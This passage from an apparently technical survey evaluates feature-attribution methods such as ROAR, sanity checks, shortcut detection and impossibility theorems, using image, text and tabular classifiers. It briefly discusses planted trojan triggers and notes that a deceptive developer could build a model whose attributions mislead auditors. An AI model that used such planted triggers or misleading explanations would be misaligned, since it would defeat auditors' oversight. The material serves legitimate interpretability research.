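The new network has been trained on images with blanked pixels from the start, so such images no longer differ from its training data. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than random removal. Cai and colleagues reproduced this on three small image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal.

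This result is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it seems, because ROAR tests a different network. Consider a classifier that recognises huskies by snow alone, and a method that correctly highlights the snow. When ROAR removes the snow and trains a new network on the altered images, that network learns to recognise the dog, and accuracy hardly falls. The method fails the test even though it correctly explained the original classifier. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a new network can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images, which the original network may never have used.

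Cai and colleagues identify another distortion, which they call the sign issue. Suppose a hazy edge appears in 70 scans of pneumonia and 30 scans of tumours. It counts towards pneumonia and against a tumour, so it has a positive score in the first group and a negative score in the second. ROAR removes the highest scores first, which deletes the edge from the pneumonia scans and leaves it in the tumour scans. Only 30% of the scans with the edge showed a tumour before the removal, but all of them do afterwards, so the new network can use the edge to identify tumours. The blanked pixels can also reveal the correct label, for instance if they trace the outline of a digit.

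One way to test an attribution method is to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and retrain the network. High accuracy after retraining is evidence for the method. A faster version of the test retrains only the network's final layer. Using 10% of the data and 10% as many passes through it, this version is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the model that needs explaining, because it keeps the original hidden layers.

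When Cai and colleagues kept the top pixels, Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on all three small datasets. They had expected this order on theoretical grounds and count the match as evidence for their test. That reasoning is weak, because a test chosen for confirming expectations cannot provide independent evidence for them. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because its baseline was the same value the test used to replace pixels.

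In this test, Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from random on Swin, an image transformer trained on the large ImageNet collection. One possible cause is that effects cancel along the path from the baseline to the input. For example, for the function (x₁ − x₂)² with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ are equal at every point on the path, so the gradient is always 0 and both features score 0. Yet setting either feature alone to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

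### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that leave the input unchanged. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In the parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also randomised individual layers separately. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

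Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the input, failed the parameter test. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures. The sharp outline of a bird in such a heatmap comes mostly from the photograph, so an engineer can't use it to find a fault in the network.

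Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input passed the randomisation test depended on how similarity was measured. The heatmaps still showed the bird after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Much of the remaining similarity comes from multiplying by the input. Black pixels always score 0, so for a white digit on a black background even an untrained network produces a picture of the digit. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed that the multiplication carries the input's structure into the heatmap, and found that the conclusions for images do not transfer directly to text.

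Passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights, not that it is right. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and displayed the resulting noise would also pass, because the noise would change completely with the weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that a small change can be enough to make a method pass. For gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, comparing the scores for all classes and setting some pixels to zero was enough. The paper suggests that this change may also improve the heatmaps, but passing the checks cannot establish that.

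Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. When a photograph contains one central object, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both fall on it. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random one. Its failure in the original test is still a good reason not to rely on it for an ordinary photograph.

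### A worked case from veterinary medicine

*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (Valerio and Ticona, 2026) shows how these checks can help in practice. Valerio and Ticona kept the weights of six pretrained image networks fixed and trained a small classifier, called a head, on top of each to sort photographs of cattle into healthy, foot-and-mouth disease and lumpy skin disease. They drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for the three convolutional networks. For the three vision transformers, they multiplied gradients by activations in the last block of layers, and they also tried LeGrad, another method for transformers.

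They compared the correlations with two reference points, which many studies lack. For each network, they had trained 25 heads with different data splits and random seeds. Heatmaps from two halves of these heads correlated at 0.950 to 0.983, and this upper reference point shows how similar two maps are when nothing important has changed. The lower reference point was the correlation with the heatmap of a different animal with the same diagnosis.

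Replacing the heads with random weights lowered the heatmaps' correlation with the originals to between 0.025 and 0.191 on 24 images. Randomising the network's last block lowered it to between −0.070 and 0.105 on 12 images. The results for LeGrad were very different.

| Transformer | Predictions that changed when the last block was random | LeGrad correlation, last block random | LeGrad correlation, all blocks random |
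|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 8 of 12 | 0.958 | 0.003 |
| CLIP | 4 of 12 | 0.938 | −0.060 |
| MAE | 6 of 12 | 0.957 | 0.122 |

With AugReg, two thirds of the diagnoses changed, but the heatmaps remained almost as similar as those from two halves of the same set of heads. A veterinarian using LeGrad would have seen nearly the same heatmap for a different diagnosis. LeGrad's maps do depend on the network, since they changed completely when all blocks were random, but they depended very little on the layers closest to the decision. Valerio and Ticona therefore published the other heatmaps.

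Those heatmaps passed the randomisation checks, but nobody has shown that they mark lesions. The checks use no information about where a lesion is, and no veterinary specialist assessed the heatmaps. The networks may also have had cues other than lesions. A simple classifier given each photograph as only 16 coloured blocks recognised 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases, probably because close-ups of open mouths have a typical layout. A heatmap that accurately showed a network using that layout would pass the same checks.

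### Scores where no word should matter

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested attributions on a task with nothing to learn. They generated texts of 20 tokens and labelled each at random. One dataset mixed full stops and commas, another arranged distinct punctuation marks in random order, and a third mixed "table", "the" and full stops. They trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, ten times each on 8,000 texts per dataset. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new texts.

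They then recorded which token each of six methods ranked first in 1,000 test texts. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. With no systematic preference, the top token should fall equally often on each position and each type of token. Kamp and colleagues measured departures from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They used it in three ways:

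- Bias-cons is the average distance between training runs of the same model. A high value means that a method's preferences depend on the random seed.
- Bias-agg is the distance between a method's choices, pooled over all ten runs, and an even spread.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method's pooled choices and those of the other five methods.

A method that chose the first of 20 positions half the time and spread its other choices evenly would have a Bias-agg of about 0.45. The table gives the average Bias-agg of the six methods.

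| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Distinct punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Every method had systematic preferences. The differences between runs were larger than random choices would produce for every combination of model, method and dataset. ModernBERT tended to have less position bias, while BERT tended to have less bias towards particular tokens. Bias-cons followed the same pattern, averaging 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT on position, and 0.19 and 0.23 respectively on token type. The plain gradient usually had the strongest position bias, reaching 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where it favoured the start of the text.

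Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect any of this. On the distinct punctuation marks, every method scored between −0.07 and 0.01, because removing tokens hardly changed the models' outputs. A sufficiency near 0 would normally count as a good result.

Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias of the most unusual methods to the methods themselves, but the experiment does not fully establish this. A model trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and that function may happen to react more to the first token than to the tenth. If it does, a method that highlights the first token is faithful to the model. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that Bias-agg cannot separate bias in the method from bias in the model. Methods give different results on the same model, so the choice of method matters, although the methods may also be measuring different things.

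In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained models to detect causality, which the models learned to do almost perfectly. The researchers joined three sentences that each expressed a causal relation and presented them in all six orders. If the model responds to the same sentence wherever it stands, the highest-scoring word should fall equally often in each position. For BERT, the methods placed it slightly more often in the last sentence. For ModernBERT, LIME had a Bias-agg of 0.01 and SHAP had 0.11, so a user's impression of whether the model favours one part of the text would depend on the method.

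### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often highlight different parts of the same input. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022, and later work has also found it. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues applied nine methods to 20 networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the retina, in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023). The heatmaps differed between methods, but there was some consensus among networks of the same architecture trained on different subsets of the data.

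In the more recent Bias-attr figures from Kamp and colleagues, the plain gradient's average distance from the other methods for position ranged from 0.08 to 0.51, compared with 0.06 to 0.31 for the others. These figures can understate disagreement because they compare choices pooled over many texts. Two methods could choose a different token in every text and still have a distance of 0 if their overall preferences were the same.

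A user with two conflicting heatmaps might check which one most other methods agree with, and Kamp and colleagues found some support for this. In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others in position also departed most from an even spread. The same was true for token type in four of the six. But part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, the one farthest from them will usually also be the farthest from an even spread.

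Agreement between attribution methods is good evidence only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. LIME and KernelSHAP can use identical masks, so a mask that produces inputs unlike the training data can distort both sets of scores. Three gradient methods that agree may share the same flaw. Even correct methods can agree without answering the user's question, as Shapley values and LIME with a wide kernel do for the two loan models.

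Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Leave-one-out and Shapley values, for example, can differ and both be correct because they measure different things. A better test than a vote among methods is to run the model on a changed input for which the two heatmaps imply different outputs, such as one with two features removed at once. All of these checks are weaker against a deceptive developer, who can build a model whose attributions mislead an auditor.

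## Whether attributions reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts

Test accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut that also works on the test data, so researchers have used heatmaps to look for shortcuts. The best-known success is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its master's reactions.

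### A tag on horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels such as "car" and "horse". One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model. Both recognised horses very accurately, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced very different heatmaps for some pictures. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small text tag naming the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

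The researchers then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had helped the researchers decide where to look among thousands of photographs, and these two edits established that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag.

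A neural network can pick up the tag as well. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a deliberately cautious heatmap, which shows low estimates of each pixel's relevance, still gave the tag high relevance for a network trained on the same collection. The paper treats this as confirmation of the shortcut, but a high relevance score is weaker evidence than seeing the network's predicted label change when the tag is changed.

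### Markers on chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive X-rays came from one source and the negative from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

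The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body and differed in style between the two sources. They highlighted arrows, image edges and the shoulder region too.

To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with the marker typical of positive images and fell with the other. Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's prediction, so they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned.

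DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of disease. Testing at other hospitals would not have revealed the whole problem, because some differences in positioning appeared in both of their datasets.

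Without such experiments, a heatmap is only grounds for suspecting that a model relies on shortcuts. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that gradient heatmaps for correct diagnoses highlighted breathing tubes, monitor wires and annotations, and says this is "possibly" due to shortcuts. The models may have used a breathing tube as a sign of severe illness, or the heatmaps may have highlighted it only because it is bright and has sharp edges.

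### Shortcuts the user does not expect

The tag and the markers were visible, and anyone who saw them highlighted would know they should not matter. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who do not know what to look for. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on one of these artefacts if adding the artefact to images of other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the artefact's class. They counted a network as clean if the figure was below 10% for every artefact and class.

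The researchers measured the visual similarity between heatmaps on a scale where identical pictures score 1. They describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the results for the plain gradient and the tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
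| Clean network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Both networks, untagged images, against each other | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The top row shows that the gradient highlights a tag the network relies on. But it highlights the tag almost as much for a clean network, and even more on the dog photographs. An engineer who relied on these heatmaps could reject a sound network.

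The bottom row shows the case where an engineer has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nothing in the heatmaps for these images would alert the engineer to the problem. The low values mean the two networks' heatmaps differ, but two clean networks might differ just as much, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on blur. The problem lies in the display as well as the scores, because highlighting the background cannot show whether the model relied on the blur or the grass.

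In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on an artefact, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The median with heatmaps was 3 even among people whom the researchers had warned about possible artefacts. The heatmaps made participants more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell below 3, to 2, only among people who had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, a concept-based method that tests a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names.

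Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using heatmaps to check a visible artefact that the user already suspects. The images should contain the artefact, and the scores should be for the class it is linked to.

### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than people can see in them. They replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts from a heatmap whether the network relies on an artefact. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time.

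The table gives the classifier's accuracy with Integrated Gradients on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. "Unrelated images" belong to other classes and do not contain the artefact.

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
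| Noise over the image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, even about heatmaps of unrelated images, in which a person would see nothing suspicious. Learning a shortcut evidently changes a network's heatmaps in general. Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier study's similarity measures. On a toy task, pure noise heatmaps scored 0.965 on the measure for detecting a known artefact, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.

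Their own approach doesn't yet help find unknown shortcuts. The classifier learns from dozens of networks that rely on a particular artefact, and anyone who can produce those networks already knows the artefact. It would be easier to add the artefact to some test images and see whether the labels change.

### Watermarks with and without a link to the class

The false alarms raise the question of what the watermark case proves about heatmaps. A highlighted watermark might mean that the model has learned to use it, or only that watermarks are conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this in February 2026 with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They created three versions of the data by adding a translucent white logo with text:

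- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- In the third version, no image had it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat (0.5 for guessing).

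| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | No watermarks in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data had learned a shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. The networks trained on balanced data did equally well on all three versions.

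Clark and colleagues then ran every network on each test image with and without the watermark, and computed heatmaps with five methods. Besides Integrated Gradients and two variants of LRP, they used Gradient SHAP, which combines SHAP with gradients, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. For each heatmap they calculated

relative importance = mean absolute score in the watermark's area / mean absolute score in the whole image.

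If the heatmaps reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the networks that use the watermark as a shortcut. Instead, it was around 2 for all three kinds of network when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains (R²).

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training |
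|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

The watermark's presence also explained 39% of the variation for an edge detector and 51% for pixel brightness. The watermark had the most importance for the networks trained without any watermarked images.

To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed practically the same. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, as did Integrated Gradients for the networks trained on confounded or balanced data. Multiplying by the input would produce this effect, because the watermark's values were now close to 0. Deconvolution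 and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its sharp edges.

A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, used the lightness of the whole image as the shortcut. The AUROC of the confounded networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. For every method except deconvolution, the importance of lightness again depended mainly on how bright the test image was.

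These results weaken the case for inferring a shortcut from a highlighted watermark, at least with these methods. The heatmaps still contain some information about training, since all five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance after confounded training than after balanced training. The difference was highly statistically significant but far too small to see in a single heatmap.

The shortcut was also moderate. A classifier that used only the watermark would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the confounded data and 0.50 on the balanced data, so networks that reached 0.79 on the balanced data must have relied heavily on the animals too. The Fisher vector classifier depended much more on its tag than these networks did on the watermark.

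Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may also match its actual effect on the network. For networks trained without watermarks, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. An attribution can correctly reflect this effect even though these networks never learned to link the watermark with dogs.

The watermark experiment covers one task and one convolutional design, and both experiments used the methods' default settings. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of each score, which removed its sign. The signs might have shown that the watermark pushed the confounded networks towards "dog". They also did not test LIME or occlusion, although occlusion would measure a network's dependence on the watermark more directly.

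### Features that help without predicting the class

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can highlight a feature that looks like a shortcut but isn't one. An example is a suppressor, which carries no information about the class by itself but helps the model get information from another feature.

Suppose that a disease adds 2 to the brightness of the lung on an X-ray, and that exposure adds an amount to the whole image that varies between patients. An empty corner of the image then shows the exposure alone, which has nothing to do with the disease. A good model could compute

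output = (lung brightness − corner brightness) / 2,

which is 1 for every patient with the disease and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with the disease and an exposure of 3, the lung has a brightness of 5 and the corner 3. With a baseline of 0, the lung scores 2.5 and the corner −1.5. An auditor might take the brightly coloured corner for a shortcut, but without it the model could not tell a diseased lung from an overexposed one.

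A translucent watermark can also act as a suppressor. If it covers some of a dog's fur, a network may use the watermark's shape to infer what the fur looks like underneath. Clark and colleagues point out that such a network doesn't need correcting, and that correcting it might make it less accurate. Suppression does not explain most of their results, though, because attributions highlighted the watermark even more in networks trained without watermarked images.

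Deletion tests do not distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, because removing either one changes the output. An auditor also has to check whether the feature on its own is associated with the class in the data, as the horse tag was but the corner of the X-ray is not.

### Planted triggers

Researchers can also create a known answer by planting a trojan, which makes a network give a chosen label whenever a small trigger appears in the image. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) tested whether 16 attribution methods could locate such triggers. It measured the average distance per pixel between each heatmap and a map that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

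Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a map of all zeros. The exception was a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013.

The blank map is a harsher comparison than it sounds, and a less informative one than the edge detector, because a heatmap can do worse than a blank map and still make the trigger obvious. Suppose the trigger covers 4% of the image. The blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels, so its average distance is 0.04. A heatmap with scores of 0.5 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has a distance of 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.068, which is worse, although its scores are ten times higher on the trigger and an engineer would spot it immediately. The test therefore shows that most heatmaps put a good deal of their score outside the trigger, but not that people would miss the trigger.

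### A shortcut that is missing from the image

A network can also make a mistake because the feature it uses as a shortcut is missing. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often labelled sheep as cows.

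For one of these mistakes, a Grad-CAM heatmap mainly highlighted the sheep. The photograph didn't contain the red square, so no heatmap of it could have displayed the square. A heatmap that highlighted the bottom right corner would have shown the user only what the photograph contained there.

Bacha and George therefore traced the output back to the training pictures. Their method first measures how strongly a training picture is related to the test picture:

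S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train)).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the network's error on a picture with respect to the network's parameters. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that reduces the error on one picture also tends to reduce it on the other. The method then scores each pixel of the training picture by how much S changes when that pixel changes slightly. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the pixel scores highlighted the square.

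The pixel scores were tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in a training picture and training for one more step. The error on the related test picture fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for random pixels. The scoring method needs the training data as well as the network's parameters, so an outside auditor can rarely use it.

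### Pooling heatmaps over a dataset

Checking heatmaps one by one is slow, and a user can miss patterns visible only across many images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps within a class. For the Fisher vector classifier, it found four groups of horse pictures. The heatmaps focused on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on the source tag in the last two, one containing upright pictures and the other wide ones.

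SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. For some aeroplane pictures, the network relied on the padding added to make them square. This padding usually continued a plain blue sky. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. Users of SpRAy don't need to suspect a particular shortcut, but a person still has to interpret the clusters.

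Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, added a statistical test for a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks: the one under audit, one that predicts the attribute, and a reference network trained for the audited task on data balanced for the attribute. It works as follows:

1. Divide every heatmap into regions and rank the regions by their mean score.
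2. Take each region's median rank over all test images, separately for each network.
3. Remove from the ranks of the audited network and the attribute network whatever the reference network's ranks can predict, and correlate what is left.
4. Shuffle the regions 10,000 times to see how often chance produces such a strong correlation.

A high correlation means that the differences between the audited and reference networks' heatmaps resemble the heatmaps of a network that predicts sex. The comparison also reduces the influence of conspicuous objects, because a bright object that gets high scores in all three networks affects the reference ranks too. Pooling can detect small but consistent differences, like those between the confounded and balanced networks in the watermark experiment.

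In one test, the networks detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In the audited network's training data, almost all patients with fluid were women and almost all without it were men. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 and moved towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions to this pattern.

The shuffling probably overstates the statistical certainty. The ResNet-50 heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which computes only 49 numbers for each of these images, but the researchers used at least 64 regions. Neighbouring regions therefore tend to have similar ranks, and shuffling them as if they were independent makes a strong chance correlation seem rarer than it is. OSCAR also requires roughly aligned images and labels for the suspected attribute, so it could have found the horse tag only if someone had already thought to label the pictures that had one.

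A single pooled ranking can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images or appears in different places. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, make the three-way comparison for each image and then group images with similar results. Across five datasets, they found that a single dataset can contain several patterns with different error rates. An auditor can use these differences to decide which images to inspect first. The resulting maps need careful reading, because a region can count as evidence of a shortcut when both the audited network and the attribute network rank it unexpectedly low.

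## What can validly be inferred from an attribution score

A negative score beside an applicant's salary does not show that earning more would help her, though she will probably conclude that it would. The score compares the model's output for her with its output for a baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that such conclusions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no more reliable than guessing.

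### The impossibility theorem

The theorem is about how a model's output changes near one input x when one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its current value and the other features stay fixed. The applicant wants to know whether the output rises or falls, and an auditor may want to know whether it changes at all when the pixels of a watermark change slightly.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

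- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs X.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and leave-one-out do not, so the theorem does not apply to them.

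Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls near x. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of answering "falls". Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all rising models, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all falling models. A user who ignores the scores and answers "falls" 80% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2.

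The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in an interval around x, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the neighbourhood is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

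Under these assumptions, every test based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Guessing already achieves equality, so no test does better.

The main step of the proof is that for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both. To build one, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the function in the neighbourhood of x and adjust it elsewhere, which changes the average baseline output and therefore the score. They can therefore build a rising model and a falling model that both score 0. A test that uses only the score must answer "falls" with the same probability, h, for both models, so its sensitivity is at most h and its specificity at most 1 − h.

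### Three models with the same score

With only one feature, completeness alone determines the score, which is f(x) − E[f(X)]. Let x be an applicant's salary minus the average salary, and let the baseline X be −2 or 2 with equal probability, so that its average is 0.

| Model | Output at −2 | Output at 2 | Score at x = 0 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | −2 | 2 | 0 | Output rises |
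| f(x) = −x | 2 | −2 | 0 | Output falls |
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| x up to 1, then slope −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | Output rises |
| x up to 1, then slope 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 | Output rises |

The applicant's salary has a score of 0 in all of the first three models, although a raise would have a different effect in each. The last two models are identical to f(x) = x for every salary between −2 and 1, but their scores are 1 and −1. The scores depend on the models' outputs for people who earn much more than this applicant.

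All of these scores are correct. A score of 0 accurately reflects that the output for this salary equals the average output over the baseline. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes this kind of correctness from usefulness. It counts an explanation as informative only if it narrows down the possible functions further than the prediction alone does. The gradient of a function that changes only in jumps, such as a random forest, is correct but uninformative.

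### Average models and trained networks

The theorem describes the worst case. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all models in the class, so a test fails if even one pair of models has the same score but behaves differently. Training may rarely produce such pairs, and knowledge about the model can also rule them out. For example, in a linear model, the score of a feature with weight w is w times the difference between its value and the baseline average, so dividing by that difference gives the effect of a one-unit change.

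Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, the family f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They evaluated the scores at x = 1, with a baseline X for which Xⁿ averages between ½ and 1. The proof also assumes that X averages 0. For these models, the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

Suppose n is 2 and the average of X² is 0.6. Then the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a = 1, the score is −0.6 even though the output is rising with a slope of 1. The signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. These models are very simple curves, so the mismatch does not require a contrived network.

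The researchers then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test inputs for each. To find the true behaviour, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions. They then checked whether the scores could predict which way the output moved and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

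On the tabular datasets, which included credit approval and wine origin, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds noise to the inputs sometimes did much better but also failed in many cases. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data can be simple enough for a gradient to stay accurate over a wider range of inputs.

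On the images (handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs), all five methods performed close to chance. Each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel by 10% usually has very little effect on a classifier's output, so we can infer almost nothing from this result about larger regions such as a tumour.

### Small changes and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can show whether a model's output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. How small the change must be depends on the model, because the proof sets the size after fixing the model. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, which correctly indicates that changing x by less than 1 has no effect on the output. But reducing x by 1.5 halves the output from 1 to 0.5, which the gradient does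 not show.

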